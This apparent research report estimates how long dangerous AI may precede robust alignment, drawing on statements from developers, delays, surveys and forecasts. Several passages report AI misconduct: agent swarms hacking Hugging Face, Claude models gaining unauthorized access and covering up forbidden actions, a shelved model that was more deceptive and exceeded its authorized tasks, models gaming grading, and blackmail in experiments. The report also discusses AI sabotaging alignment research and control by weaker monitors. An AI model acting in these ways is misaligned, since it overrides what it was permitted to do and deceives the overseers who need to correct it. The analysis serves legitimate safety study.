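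Amodei may have had an even shorter gap in mind. In the same essay, he argued for limiting chip exports to China so that democracies could spend part of their lead on interpretability. He thought a lead of one or two years could determine whether the interpretability scan essentially works by the time AI becomes transformative. His argument makes sense only if the scan might be late by a year or two at most.

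In September 2026, Amodei again used the figure of a year or two. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this much extra time before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for alignment. He didn't say it would be enough to finish the alignment work.

That essay also gave a nearer date for danger. The swarm of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face led Amodei to fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If the gap starts then, between March and September 2027, and ends with the scan, it lasts about two and a half to eight years. Such a swarm would be far less capable than a superintelligence, so methods weaker than robust alignment could contain it.

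### Where the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic had also set a nearer goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By the same subtraction, meeting it would leave a gap of a year or less. But this is a lower standard than the MRI, because a scan that detects most problems could still miss a model that hides its goals, which is the problem that worries people most. "By 2027" could also mean either the start or the end of the year.

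When Anthropic set the goal, Amodei wrote that its researchers had found over 30 million features, which are internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3% of the total.

The company's interpretability team has since shifted effort from fully understanding how models work toward research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explained the change in early December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text miss more. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

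The goal therefore looks unmet. The tools help investigate a model after it misbehaves, but a team that could reliably detect most problems beforehand would have less need to do this. If the deadline is the end of 2027, Anthropic still has about a year.

The change of direction also weakens the longer estimate, because Amodei's 5 to 10 years assumed that interpretability would stay on its "current trajectory". Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward directly solving problems that matter for AGI going well (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). These changes may produce useful tools sooner, but they make it less clear when anyone will have the full scan, or whether anyone is still trying to build it.

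### Why a scan isn't the same as alignment

Amodei compared interpretability to an MRI, which doctors use to find a disease that they then need a way to treat. He described it as an independent test of whether a model's training has worked. He warned developers against training a model directly on the results, because the test would then no longer be independent. Even using it too often to adjust the training would gradually make it less independent. A developer with perfect interpretability but no good training method would be able to tell that its model was misaligned but not fix it.

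People might also close the gap without the scan, much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027* by having its model reason in English. Amodei added in a footnote that interpretability isn't the only tool for reducing risk. His dates of 2030 to 2035 are therefore for one important tool, and robust alignment could come earlier or later.

Anthropic has had more success with dates for narrower tasks. In February 2026, it aimed to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards by January 2027, one that did at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October, almost three months early. It had a technical approach in mind from the start and a clear way to tell when it was done, and alignment has neither of these. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic measures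 itself against five aims, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and it is much harder to tell when that has happened.

### OpenAI's abandoned date for alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence in four years. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed. It also said superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

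These dates implied that alignment might come first. Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, two and a half years before the end of the decade. If superintelligence had arrived in 2026, it would have come about a year before July 2027.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI gave up on the plan before anyone could see whether it would work, so the four-year goal is weak evidence of how long alignment takes. The episode shows that meeting a developer's date for alignment depends on the developer continuing to fund the work.

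In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The arrival of an automated AI researcher is close to what this report calls the start of takeoff.

OpenAI's current proposals for alignment set conditions instead of dates. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would stay within the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone", according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). If developers kept to such a rule, they would delay the dangerous system until the safety work was done, however long that took. But the milestone is for monitoring, which is easier than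 robust alignment. Larsen and colleagues also point out that companies could game a limit on perplexity.

OpenAI's dates yield a gap only when combined with the old four-year estimate. If four years was realistic, the first ten months of work still counted, and a similar team started again in December 2026, it would finish in February 2030, almost two years after OpenAI's date for the automated researcher. OpenAI has never endorsed this calculation, and the four years were a goal, so the actual gap could easily be longer.

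The Superalignment plan also makes March 2028 an odd date to measure the gap from. The team aimed first to build an AI that could do alignment research at about human level, then to have many copies of it do most of the work. An automated AI researcher would be much the same thing, so if OpenAI still intends to solve alignment this way, much of the work can't start until about March 2028, when the danger may be starting too. The gap would then be the time the AIs take to finish plus the time people need to check the result.

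### Google DeepMind's lack of a date

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind called it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, but stressed the uncertainty. It gave no date for solving alignment. It aimed for an "anytime" approach, which relies on safeguards that a company could quickly add to its existing methods if powerful AI arrived early.

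This approach should keep the gap short if safeguards can evolve along with the models, as Leike expects. But DeepMind's plan doesn't include an estimate of how long it would take to find new safeguards if the existing ones stop working at some level of capability, so DeepMind's statements can't support either a long gap or a short one.

### How a six-week delay becomes two or three days

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

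Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project had modeled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small mainly because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, so a training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls the improvements that accumulate during the delay an "algorithmic overhang".

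Anthropic mostly loses the extra help its researchers would have had from the new model. If that model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about 2.5 days. This calculation is much simpler than the group's simulation, but it shows how a long delay to one model can be a short delay to progress. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the same six weeks would set research back by 21 days. A delay of this kind would therefore slow progress more later in takeoff, when each model speeds up research more than the last.

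Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. This slows progress more because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to extend the estimates to superintelligence. The median delays, if developers keep to the rule throughout takeoff, are:

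| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock point out that these delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In their 60-day result, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require waiting almost six months, and a two-year delay almost a year. All of these figures come from versions of the same model, so they aren't independent evidence.

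The figure of two or three days also doesn't account for how Anthropic uses the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If this brings robust alignment forward by a month, the gap shrinks by a month, even though the dangerous system arrives almost on schedule. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect, and part of the effort goes into protecting the model from theft, which doesn't help align it.

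The delay is mainly evidence of how much of its lead a company will give up. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up as much as half of that lead to meet a standard for one generation of models.

In 2025, Amodei doubted that even companies in democratic countries could slow down at all, and compared trying to stopping a freight train with one's toe. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible. He expected interpretability to be the most likely source of that evidence, but the attack on Hugging Face helped change his mind.

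Amodei and Lifland still disagree about how much time is necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development and wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doesn't believe that people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

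### What the shelved OpenAI model shows about repair

OpenAI has also slowed down, pausing some of its training in August 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for concern, early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

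In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, five to nine weeks after the report.

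OpenAI may have repaired a misaligned model in about two months, which would be encouraging because a developer that can fix each model so quickly might keep the gap short. But the dates also fit other explanations. GPT-6.2 may come from a separate training run already under way, in which case the interval is unrelated to repair. OpenAI may also have started work on the problem long before the news came out. And a model can pass the tests because its developers fixed the behavior the tests measure but not its cause.

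Working out the repair time would require knowing when OpenAI found the problem, how it trained each model and how both did on the same tests. Testing GPT-6.2 in situations that its developers hadn't used to improve it would also help. Even then, the repair time would be for a model that people can still examine and shelve, and wouldn't apply to one capable enough to hide the problem.

Anthropic's experience suggests that alignment problems can be slow to fix. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Another incident followed in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions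 to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in the reports it publishes with its models.

Anthropic had therefore found these problems at least one model earlier and had not eliminated them. The testers had deliberately turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks, so ordinary users were better protected than the incidents suggest. But those safeguards block harmful actions without changing the model's tendency to attempt them. Better detection would have helped little, since Anthropic already knew about the problems.

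### How incentives could bias the dates

An AI company benefits from predicting that powerful AI will come soon, because this makes its work look important to investors and recruits. It also benefits from predicting that alignment will be solved soon, because this makes continuing to build seem responsible. These two biases partly cancel out in estimates of the time between the two events. If Amodei's dates for the "country of geniuses" and the "MRI" for AI models are both two years too early, the gap between them is still right.

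Other incentives affect estimates of the gap itself. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the field and inducing competitors to copy its safety practices. Amodei writes that this strategy works better for the company in front. He would find it much harder to defend building frontier models at all if he thought that alignment would take thirty years, which gives him a reason to underestimate the gap.

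Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interpretability. Amodei wrote that the company would try to use the research to gain a unique advantage in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. That interest could make him too optimistic about when the tools will be ready, although he raised it mainly to goad competitors into investing more in the research.

Critics often suspect the opposite bias. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* describes and rejects the accusation that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position or slow down competitors. If the accusation is right, he has a reason to exaggerate the gap, because a longer gap strengthens the case for rules that only large companies can afford. But rules that block training would also hurt Anthropic, so his policy proposals are a fairly poor way to gain an advantage unless he expects the rules to be weak.

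*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also filed documents with the American securities regulator in 2026 for a public sale of shares. A company preparing to sell shares wants to reassure buyers, but it also has a legal reason to disclose risks, so that shareholders can't later accuse it of hiding them.

Actions that set a company back are better evidence than statements, because a company that didn't take the danger seriously would be less likely to take them. OpenAI gave up an October release, and Anthropic gave up some of its lead. But both gained a reputation for caution at a time when politicians were considering new rules. The AI Futures Project is also biased, since it wants a much longer slowdown and a small estimate of Anthropic's delay supports its case, though it volunteered that the estimate was slightly too low.

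Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Amodei conceded in his September essay that Anthropic still chooses what to include in its own safety reports (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it had only the report to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. Anthropic has since begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which could eventually let them see how long the company takes to fix a problem after finding it.

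## Surveys and forecasts by researchers

AI developers have reasons to give dates earlier or later than they believe. Surveys reach many researchers who have less at stake, but none of the surveys below includes a question about the time between dangerous AI and robust alignment or defense. Researchers have given dates for powerful AI, probabilities of extinction and opinions on how hard alignment is, usually in answer to separate questions. A few questions on forecasting sites address the gap more directly, but not many people have answered them.

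### What researchers have told the surveys

AI Impacts ran the largest survey in October 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They emailed about 18,500 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, and found no sign that answers from the other 85% would have changed the results much.

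In one question, 1,714 respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Most takeoff models put superintelligence one to three years after AI automates AI research, which is an earlier starting point than the survey's. The typical respondent therefore expects a much slower takeoff than the modelers do.

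For risk, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent who got this question saw one of three versions:

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
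| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version is a special case of the first, so its probability can't really be higher, yet the median is twice as high.

Respondents were not asked when alignment would be solved. They read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI, people get exactly what they ask for and not what they want. About 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. The dated questions closest to the subject of a remedy were about honesty. The median respondent thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI's choices, and gave an even chance that in 2043 people could trust at least some leading systems to explain their actions accurately. The second date is four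 years before the median date for AI that outperforms humans at everything, but an AI that explains itself accurately can still have the wrong goals.

By January 2026, AI Impacts had published a reanalysis of this survey and a guide to its methods, but no newer results.

In May 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, published *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which gave the views of about 125 alignment researchers. They had answered an open invitation on two online forums, so there is no response rate. They rated the claim that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The most common answer was "somewhat disagree", and AE Studio now says fewer than one in ten believe today's methods will succeed in time. Most also thought AGI was more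 than five years away.

These answers suggest that most alignment researchers expected a gap, but they don't show how long it would be. Someone who expects alignment a month after AGI and someone who expects it forty years after would both disagree with the claim. The claim is also about the current course of research, so a respondent could disagree with it and still expect a new idea, or a great deal of AI labor, to solve the problem in time.

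The most recent large survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, about 60 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. 264 experts and superforecasters remained in the panel from the first wave in mid-2025 to the eighth in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the economically useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a year of 2050. After accounting for the 20% chance that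 it doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of a panel survey, in which experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For a scenario of slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans, the median estimates were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

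### The questions that come closest to the gap

In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that someone would solve the *control problem* before AGI, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI safe, such as restricting what it can do. The other 90% covers gaps of any length. It also includes cases where someone finds a solution after AGI but before superintelligence, which would leave no gap if only superintelligence is dangerous.

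By autumn 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that anyone would solve the control problem before "weak" AGI. Weak AGI is an easier milestone that should arrive earlier, so this probably isn't a tenfold loss of confidence. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, which concerns OpenAI's old four-year goal, also shows a 1% chance that the company will announce success on superintelligence alignment by June 2027.

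Two other questions measure time from the arrival of AGI, so they give the chance that something like the gap exceeds a certain length. In Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, traders put a 35% chance on leading researchers and leading AIs saying, one year after AGI, that they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. If having such a plan closed the gap, there would be a 65% chance of a gap longer than a year. But an agreed plan may still take years to carry out, and traders have bet very little of the site's play money on the question. In *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, will_aldred (2024) asked about a related problem, roughly whether AIs will reason well about philosophy. The 44 forecasters gave an 11% chance that this problem will be solved within five years of AGI.

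Nobody can collect winnings or points on such questions after human extinction, so a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to give much weight to futures in which alignment comes too late to prevent it. The same flaw affects the Metaculus forecast of a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI.

Another market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, covers possible reasons for that outcome. Traders give 19% to a fairly simple training method working and 18% to progress being so gradual that each discovery makes the next experiment safe. The gap would be short or absent in both cases. These probabilities assume an okay outcome, so they don't give the overall chance of a short gap.

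### Why a risk estimate doesn't reveal the gap

It might seem possible to work backwards from the extinction estimates, since a longer gap means more risk. That would require knowing how dangerous each year of the gap is, which depends on how careful developers are. Suppose three respondents all put the chance of extinction at about 10%:

| Length of the gap | How developers behave | Risk per year | Total risk |
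|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Recklessly | 10% | 10% |
| 5 years | With some care | 2.1% | 10% |
| 20 years | Very carefully | 0.5% | 10% |

A fourth respondent could reach 10% by giving an 80% chance of no gap and a 50% chance of extinction if there is one. A survey would record 10% for all of these respondents, but their differences matter for policy. Slowing AI down by a year would remove all of the risk in the first row and only about a twentieth of it in the last.

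Comparing slow and rapid progress doesn't solve this, because rapid progress also makes AI dangerous sooner, which leaves more dangerous years before 2050. A constant risk of 0.25% a year adds up to about 5% by 2050 if the danger starts in 2030, and to 1% if it starts in 2046. The earlier start could therefore produce the panel's fivefold difference even if developers were equally careful in both scenarios and the gap, once open, lasted equally long. Many panelists did give a reason that seems to concern the gap, which is that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

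### Why median dates can't simply be subtracted

A survey could ask for two dates, one for dangerous AI and one for alignment, and subtract the medians. This can be badly wrong if a person's two dates depend on each other. Suppose Ana and Ben each consider three futures equally likely:

| | Dangerous AI | Alignment (Ana) | Gap (Ana) | Alignment (Ben) | Gap (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes early | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years | 2040 | 12 years |
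| AI comes in between | 2032 | 2035 | 3 years | 2031 | −1 year |
| AI comes late | 2045 | 2040 | −5 years | 2035 | −10 years |

Ana thinks better AI speeds up alignment research, so if dangerous AI comes later, she expects robust alignment to come later too. Ben thinks dangerous AI will come early only if companies race and neglect safety. If it comes in 2032, he expects the reason to be that governments slowed it down and paid for alignment research. If it comes in 2045, he expects that progress will have stalled and that alignment researchers will have needed until 2035 because they had no advanced models to study.

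Ana and Ben would both give a survey median dates of 2032 for dangerous AI and 2035 for alignment. Subtracting these gives a gap of three years, which is right for Ana. But Ben's median gap is minus one year, meaning he thinks alignment will probably come first. He also sees a one-in-three chance of a twelve-year gap, while Ana expects no gap longer than three years. To distinguish their views, a survey would have to ask for the gap directly, or ask when alignment would arrive for each possible date of dangerous AI.

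Some median forecasts on Metaculus don't fit together. In 2026 its forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after that. Adding these medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for full AGI, November 2030, though superintelligence can hardly come before AGI. Each forecast is reasonable on its own, but different people answered the questions, and the distributions are wide and lopsided. For the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, Metaculus shows a range of 8 months to almost ten years beside the median.

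Individual forecasts are just as wide. Toby Ord's 80% range for transformative AI, in Forethought, runs from 3 to 100 years from now. Choosing a slightly different point in such a range changes the arrival date by more years than most published estimates of the gap between dangerous AI and robust alignment or defense.

### Researchers who expect danger within a few years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading.

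Three years from that event is November 2029. A takeover by then would mean that someone had built a dangerous system before alignment arrived. Christiano therefore sees a high risk that the gap starts before the end of 2029, but he gave no date for its end. He also seems far more worried than the expert panel, whose median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 1% even if progress is rapid. The panel was asked about a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a takeover might not kill anyone, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

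Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute before co-founding the research nonprofit Resolution. He told Reed (2026) in an 80,000 Hours interview in June that superintelligence could come in two to three years, though it might take 10 to 20. He describes the leading companies' plans as a mixture of training models to have a good character, having models help supervise one another, and monitoring them closely for bad behavior. He thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will.

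Irving's main concern is a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them. All the evidence so far comes from models below that point. He and Dario Amodei disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected a model trained on enough good behavior to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving's doubts come partly from his work at DeepMind, where his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. After they also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. He accepts that better models generalize better but doesn't think people should count on it.

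Irving thinks the gap could be zero, because present methods may already be good enough without anyone knowing it. It will take much longer before anyone can show that they are. His nonprofit hopes to shorten that time with mathematical theory and small experiments that imitate the problems of superhuman AI, since researchers can't study those problems directly in current models. He thinks AI could automate much of the theoretical work, because models can already propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs.

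He favors slowing AI down now. He argues that even a pause of a few months just before a dangerous training run would help, because developers could then use safer algorithms that are two to ten times slower. This is an unusually concrete figure for the alignment tax. A company with a lead of a few months couldn't use algorithms ten times slower for long without an agreement that binds its competitors.

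### Researchers who think current methods nearly suffice

Others have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer.

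One of their reasons is that language models learn from human writing. In the 2010s, researchers expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system what people value. Garriga-Alonso thinks today's models understand human values fairly well before developers start aligning them. Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected, and he is hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones.

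Dalrymple's new estimate of 5–8% assumes no further progress on alignment, so it can't depend on better methods arriving soon. The figure is compatible with two views. He may think that present methods will probably turn out to be robust, so there is no gap. Or he may think that they will never be robust but people would usually survive anyway, in which case the gap never closes but the risk during it is low.

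The main reply is that models aren't yet superhuman. Jan Leike, who is fairly hopeful, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods by trying to break them, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt says these oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will start to break once models are far beyond human ability. Understanding human values also doesn't make a model act on them. Models have used blackmail and deception in experiments designed to provoke misbehavior.

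In his reply, Stuart Russell says he thinks aligned AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standard society accepts for nuclear reactors. He thinks they won't do this without regulation. By that standard, a 5% chance of extinction is far too high, and the period between dangerous AI and robust alignment continues long after Dalrymple's worries have mostly gone.

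Scott Alexander is more optimistic than most people who work on AI safety. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives 2034 as his median date for it. He then gives unusually explicit estimates of how long it will be until humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them: a 25% chance of less than 3 years, a 50% chance of less than 10 and a 75% chance of less than 50. He calls these numbers hand-wavy.

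He hopes that AI will solve alignment during that period. The least capable AI that can do it might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since companies could run millions of copies for centuries of subjective time. If such an AI exists before humans lose the ability to stop an AI, there would be no gap between dangerous AI and robust alignment. He accepts that alignment may be harder to automate than other work, because parts of it are philosophical and hard to grade, and that a misaligned AI could deliberately do it badly. But he points out that a misaligned AI also needs to solve alignment, to make its successor share its goals. It would have to do good research in secret while giving humans a convincing fake, and he thinks humans would have a fair chance of catching it.

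Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. He also thinks a very good alignment team with plenty of compute and years to work would make doom 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre team in a hurry. The gap between Greenblatt's best and worst plans is much larger, at 68 points, probably in part because those plans also differ in what governments do.

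### Who answers, how they are asked and how soon the answers date

Forecasts can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 170 times less. The average forecast in such a project depends mainly on how many people of each kind the organizers invited. AE Studio's sample probably leans toward concern, because people who join alignment forums presumably worry about AI more than most researchers do. It also leans toward beginners, as only about 40% of respondents had been in the field for two years or more.

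The wording of a question also has a large effect on forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and did the reverse with the other half. The median wait for AI that outperforms humans at every task was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. The forecast date was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events.

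In an early wave, the expert panel estimated what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, but the organizers reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would answer 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Answers to the panel's AGI question also depend on what panelists expect others to agree to, so the 2050 forecast may partly reflect how long they expect a majority to take to agree.

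Forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI researchers in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could probably do so by 2023. In spring 2026, the expert panel's median forecast was that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

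Despite these surprises, forecasts tend to keep AGI about the same number of years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a historical tendency to place it 15 to 25 years in the future. AI authors in 2023 and the panel's experts in 2026 both put their milestones 24 years away. This may be a coincidence, since the definitions and samples differ, but it is a reason not to rely on either date. If AI keeps arriving sooner than experts predict, the gap will start earlier than their median forecasts.

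In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens asked Metaculus forecasters to estimate the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. Forecasters revise their answers continuously, and their median estimate fell from 42 months in late 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 28 in 2026, a drop of a third in under two years.

The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey answered in early 2024, before any of these revisions. It isn't obvious how they would change their answers today. AGI looks closer than most of them expected, which leaves less time to solve alignment, but Dalrymple, at least, has found the models better aligned than he feared.

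## Measurements of how fast capabilities spread

Most forecasts estimate when the first dangerous system will appear. The possible harm during the gap also depends on how soon other developers can build one and how much of the world AI is running by then. Recent measurements of the *proliferation lag*, the time from when one developer has a capability until many others have it, range from roughly two to eight months. Estimates of the *adoption lag*, the time from when a capability exists until the economy or government uses it widely, range from a few years to several decades.

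A short proliferation lag gives more developers the chance to make a fatal mistake, but how much this matters depends on the length of the gap. With a lag of six months, a four-month gap like the one in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending closes before anyone else catches up. In a ten-year gap, many developers have the dangerous capability for nine and a half years, and doubling the lag would only reduce that to nine. Doubling it helps most when the gap is a year or two. In an 18-month gap, for example, it cuts the time with many capable developers from twelve months to six.

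A short adoption lag puts AI in charge of more companies, weapons and power stations, so a misaligned system would have more ways to cause harm. But fast adoption also gives defenders better tools and exposes ordinary failures while people can still learn from them. Slower adoption can therefore raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, whereas slower proliferation usually lowers it.

### How far behind other developers are

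The best measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run as soon as the developer releases them. Researchers give both kinds of model the same tests, then find when a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the results also give a rough idea of how far China trails the United States.

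Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study of 2023 to 2025. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

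The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models using a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty and calculates the chance of success from the difference. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for another Chinese model, six months overall and four in cybersecurity.

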